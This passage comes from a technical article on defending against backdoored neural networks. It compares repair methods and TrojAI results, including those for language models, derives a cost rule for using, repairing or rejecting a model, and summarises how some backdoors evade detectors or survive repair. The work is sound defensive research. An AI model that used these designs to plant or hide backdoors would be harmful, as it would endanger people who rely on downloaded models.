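| I-BAU, related to adversarial training | 6.8 | 0.9% to 33.5% |
| ARGD, a form of distillation | 3.4 | 0.8% to 9.6% |
| NAD | 0.6 | 1.9% to 71.3% |
| MCR, which works from two versions of the model | 0.4 | 0.0% to 97.7% |

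The losses from the first two methods are a reason to check a model for a backdoor before trying to repair it. NAD and MCR barely harmed the clean model, but Li and colleagues object that they do not repair poisoned models well enough. This criticism is fair for MCR, which barely weakened one attack and often failed to restore the right answers even when it stopped an attack. It is less convincing for NAD, which cut attack success to 11% or less in 11 of the 12 cases.

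The defender in these tests had 100 clean images per class. With 10 per class, NAD left a BadNets attack working 89% of the time. ARGD stopped that attack, but the poisoned model's accuracy fell from 91% to 49%. A user with little clean data may therefore have to choose between a repair that leaves the backdoor mostly working and one that makes the model much less accurate.

Li and colleagues' own method repairs a model only after a trigger search has flagged it, so it leaves a clean model unchanged as long as the search raises no false alarm. The search raised none in this comparison, but only one of the models was clean. The method also doesn't repair a backdoor that the search misses.

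Repairing every model could make sense if the harm to clean models is small enough. TrojAI's fidelity score can measure that harm. A clean model has no attack to remove, so the programme set the attack factor in the formula to 1, which makes the score the share of accuracy the model keeps after repair.

Reese and colleagues report the results of three methods on TrojAI's street-sign classifiers:

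| Method | Attack success after repair | Accuracy of poisoned models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple weight pruning | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Learned correction | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 (0.94 in the text) |

Clean models were right only about half the time after pruning, but 98% of the time after the learned correction. The report gives the correction's fidelity as 0.97 in its table and 0.94 in its text, and 0.94 fits the table's other columns better. If half the models were clean, and attack success and accuracy were both close to 1 before repair, the average scores for the three methods would be 0.52, 0.79 and 0.94.

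On the same assumptions, leaving every model alone would score 0.50, because the clean models would get 1 and the poisoned ones 0. Pruning was hardly better than that. If only 1 model in 1,000 were poisoned, doing nothing would score 0.999 and beat the learned correction's 0.98. The correction scores higher only if more than about 2% of models are poisoned. But a working backdoor lowers fidelity only as much as a complete loss of accuracy does, although it could be much worse in a model that guards a bank's payments.

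The learned correction is also hard for a downloader to reproduce. It is a second network, trained on 288 classifiers, half of them poisoned, that reads the suspect model's activations and corrects them. The network also needs reference images. In a separate test, attack success after correction rose from 18% to 29% when these images came from a different domain, and the accuracy of clean models fell from 97% to 91%.

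For language models, TrojAI's results were much worse. In December 2024, the entry with the highest fidelity on the leaderboard scored 0.52. It kept the average MMLU score at about 0.58, close to the 0.59 of the programme's example entry, but attacks still succeeded 66% of the time. Another team cut attack success to about 40%, but its repaired models scored 0.25 on MMLU, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

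### A rule for using, repairing or rejecting a model

Whether repair is worth its cost depends on how harmful an attack would be. The choice can be written with five quantities:

- p is the chance that this model is poisoned, given everything the user knows, including any detector's verdict.
- H is the expected harm from using a model with a working backdoor. It allows for the possibility that the attacker never uses the trigger.
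- c is the loss from repair, including lost accuracy and the cost of the computation.
- q is the chance that repair fails if the model is poisoned.
- R is the cost of rejecting the model, for example the price of training another one.

The expected costs are then

use as it is: p · H

repair: c + p · q · H

reject: R

Repair costs less than use when c < p · (1 − q) · H, and less than rejection when c + p · q · H < R. Solving both for p gives the range in which repair is the best choice:

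c / ((1 − q) · H) < p < (R − c) / (q · H)

If p is below this range, the user should use the model as it is, and if p is above it, they should reject the model. If c is more than (1 − q) · R, the range is empty. The user should then skip repair, use the model if p is below R / H, and otherwise reject it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack would cost the user £1 million, rejecting the model costs £50,000, and repair costs £2,000 but fails one time in five. Repair is then the best choice if the chance of poisoning is between 0.25% and 24%. If 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, the user should leave an untested model alone. If the detector from the earlier illustration flags the model, the chance rises to 3.7% and the user should repair it, even though the alarm is probably false. If 1 model in 10 is poisoned, the user should repair an untested model and reject a flagged one, which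 has an 81% chance of being poisoned.

The same figures give the average cost per model of different policies, ignoring the cost of running the detector:

| Policy | 1 in 1,000 poisoned | 1 in 10 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Use every model | £1,000 | £100,000 |
| Repair every model | £2,200 | £22,000 |
| Reject every model | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Repair flagged models, use the rest | £360 | £32,100 |
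| Reject flagged models, repair the rest | £3,100 | £10,000 |

When poisoned models are rare, it is better to run a detector first and repair only the models it flags, as Li and colleagues argue. When they are common, repairing every model is better, because the detector misses 15% of the poisoned ones. The best policy in that case is to use the detector to decide which models to reject, and to repair the rest.

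The disagreement therefore comes down to the models that pass the detector. Repairing them is worthwhile if

c < (chance that a model that passes is poisoned) × (1 − q) × H

In the example, repair must therefore cost less than about £120 per model if 1 in 1,000 is poisoned, and less than about £13,300 if 1 in 10 is. A repair that takes a few minutes and barely reduces accuracy could meet even the £120 limit, but one that reduces accuracy by 19 points probably could not.

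The rule requires numbers that users mostly don't have. They can measure the lost accuracy on clean examples and estimate R from the price of an alternative. H is harder to estimate, and nobody knows what share of models are poisoned, which is the starting point for p. A user can still try several values of p, and if the decision is the same at 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in 1,000, the exact value within that range doesn't matter.

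The value of q depends on the attack. It is close to 0 for tasks that the proofs of blind repair cover. For language models, the best TrojAI entry suggests about 0.66, if the remaining attack success is a fair estimate of the chance of failure. If q takes that value and the other figures stay the same, the range in which repair is the best choice shrinks to between 0.6% and 7%.

### Attackers who have to evade both defences

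The example uses the same q for flagged models and for those that pass. But the backdoors that a detector misses may be easier or harder to remove than those it finds. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that the missed ones were often easier to remove when the attacker could only poison the training data. In their scenario, an honest company trains an image classifier on pictures from the web, some of which an attacker has altered. Poisoning more pictures makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

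On CIFAR-10, a patch attack with 5 poisoned images succeeded 69% of the time, and the detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.56, close to guessing. With 20 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, but the ROC-AUC rose to 0.80. In the repair tests, removing the backdoor lowered accuracy by about 1 point when 10 images were poisoned and by nearly 2 points when 2,000 were.

One detector needs a repaired copy of the model, so the defender has to repair a copy before knowing whether the model is poisoned. The detector then searches for a pattern that fools the original but not the copy. Such a pattern is more likely to be a planted trigger than an ordinary weakness, because repair does not remove ordinary weaknesses. This detector did better than Neural Cleanse, which often found patterns unrelated to the trigger.

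The table shows six attacks on ImageNet. The defender had clean data equal to 1% of the training set and stopped the repair before accuracy fell by more than 2 points.

| Attack | Attack success before repair | ROC-AUC of the detector | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Adaptive patch | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Adaptive blend | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
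| Reflection | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial pattern | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Image warping | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

The three attacks that best survived repair were easy to detect, and the two that were hard to detect barely survived it. The reflection attack neither evaded detection nor survived repair. With 2.5% clean data, repair cut the success rate of all six attacks to 5% or less. The evidence for a trade-off between evading detection and surviving repair is still limited, because the ImageNet detection results come from only a few models per attack and each repair result comes from a single run. The two attacks that were hard to detect were also the weakest before repair.

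These results support using both defences. Lukas and Kerschbaum count a defence as successful if it either detects the backdoor or repairs it, and none of the existing data-poisoning attacks they tested defeated both. On CIFAR-10, detection was unreliable, with a ROC-AUC between 0.65 and 0.76, but repair worked on all of these attacks. On CLIP, a much larger model that links images and text, repair mostly failed within the 2-point limit, but detection was reliable. In the rule, q is lower among the models that pass, so repairing them is more worthwhile.

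A defender can also choose a repair's settings without having the attacker's trigger. They plant their own simple backdoor, try different settings, and keep those that remove it best without lowering accuracy too much. Lukas and Kerschbaum tuned every repair this way, using a BadNets patch. On CIFAR-10, the settings they chose for their own repair also cut the success rates of five other kinds of attack to 4% or less. A user could estimate q in the same way, but the estimate would be too low if the attacker had designed the backdoor to resist repair.

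Lukas and Kerschbaum designed two such backdoors. The first splits the trigger into eight patterns, plants each separately, and shows several at once during the attack. It still worked at least 35% of the time after repair, but was easy to detect. The second requires the attacker to control the training. The attacker trains the backdoor into a small random subset of the weights and trains all the weights on clean data. This backdoor still worked at least 75% of the time after repair, and the detector's ROC-AUC was at most 0.66. An attacker who uploads a finished model has this control, so a downloader can rely on the trade-off only if they trust whoever trained the model.

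Even an attacker who can only poison data may accept a backdoor that works only sometimes. Lukas and Kerschbaum treat a model as repaired once attack success is 5% or less. At a 5% success rate, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Reese and colleagues tested whether TrojAI's detectors could find such weaker backdoors. On models that answer questions, most detectors did almost as well as they had on the original test models, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. Results varied widely on 12 language models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Of the four detectors that had ranked the original test models perfectly, the worst did little better than guessing on the weaker backdoors.
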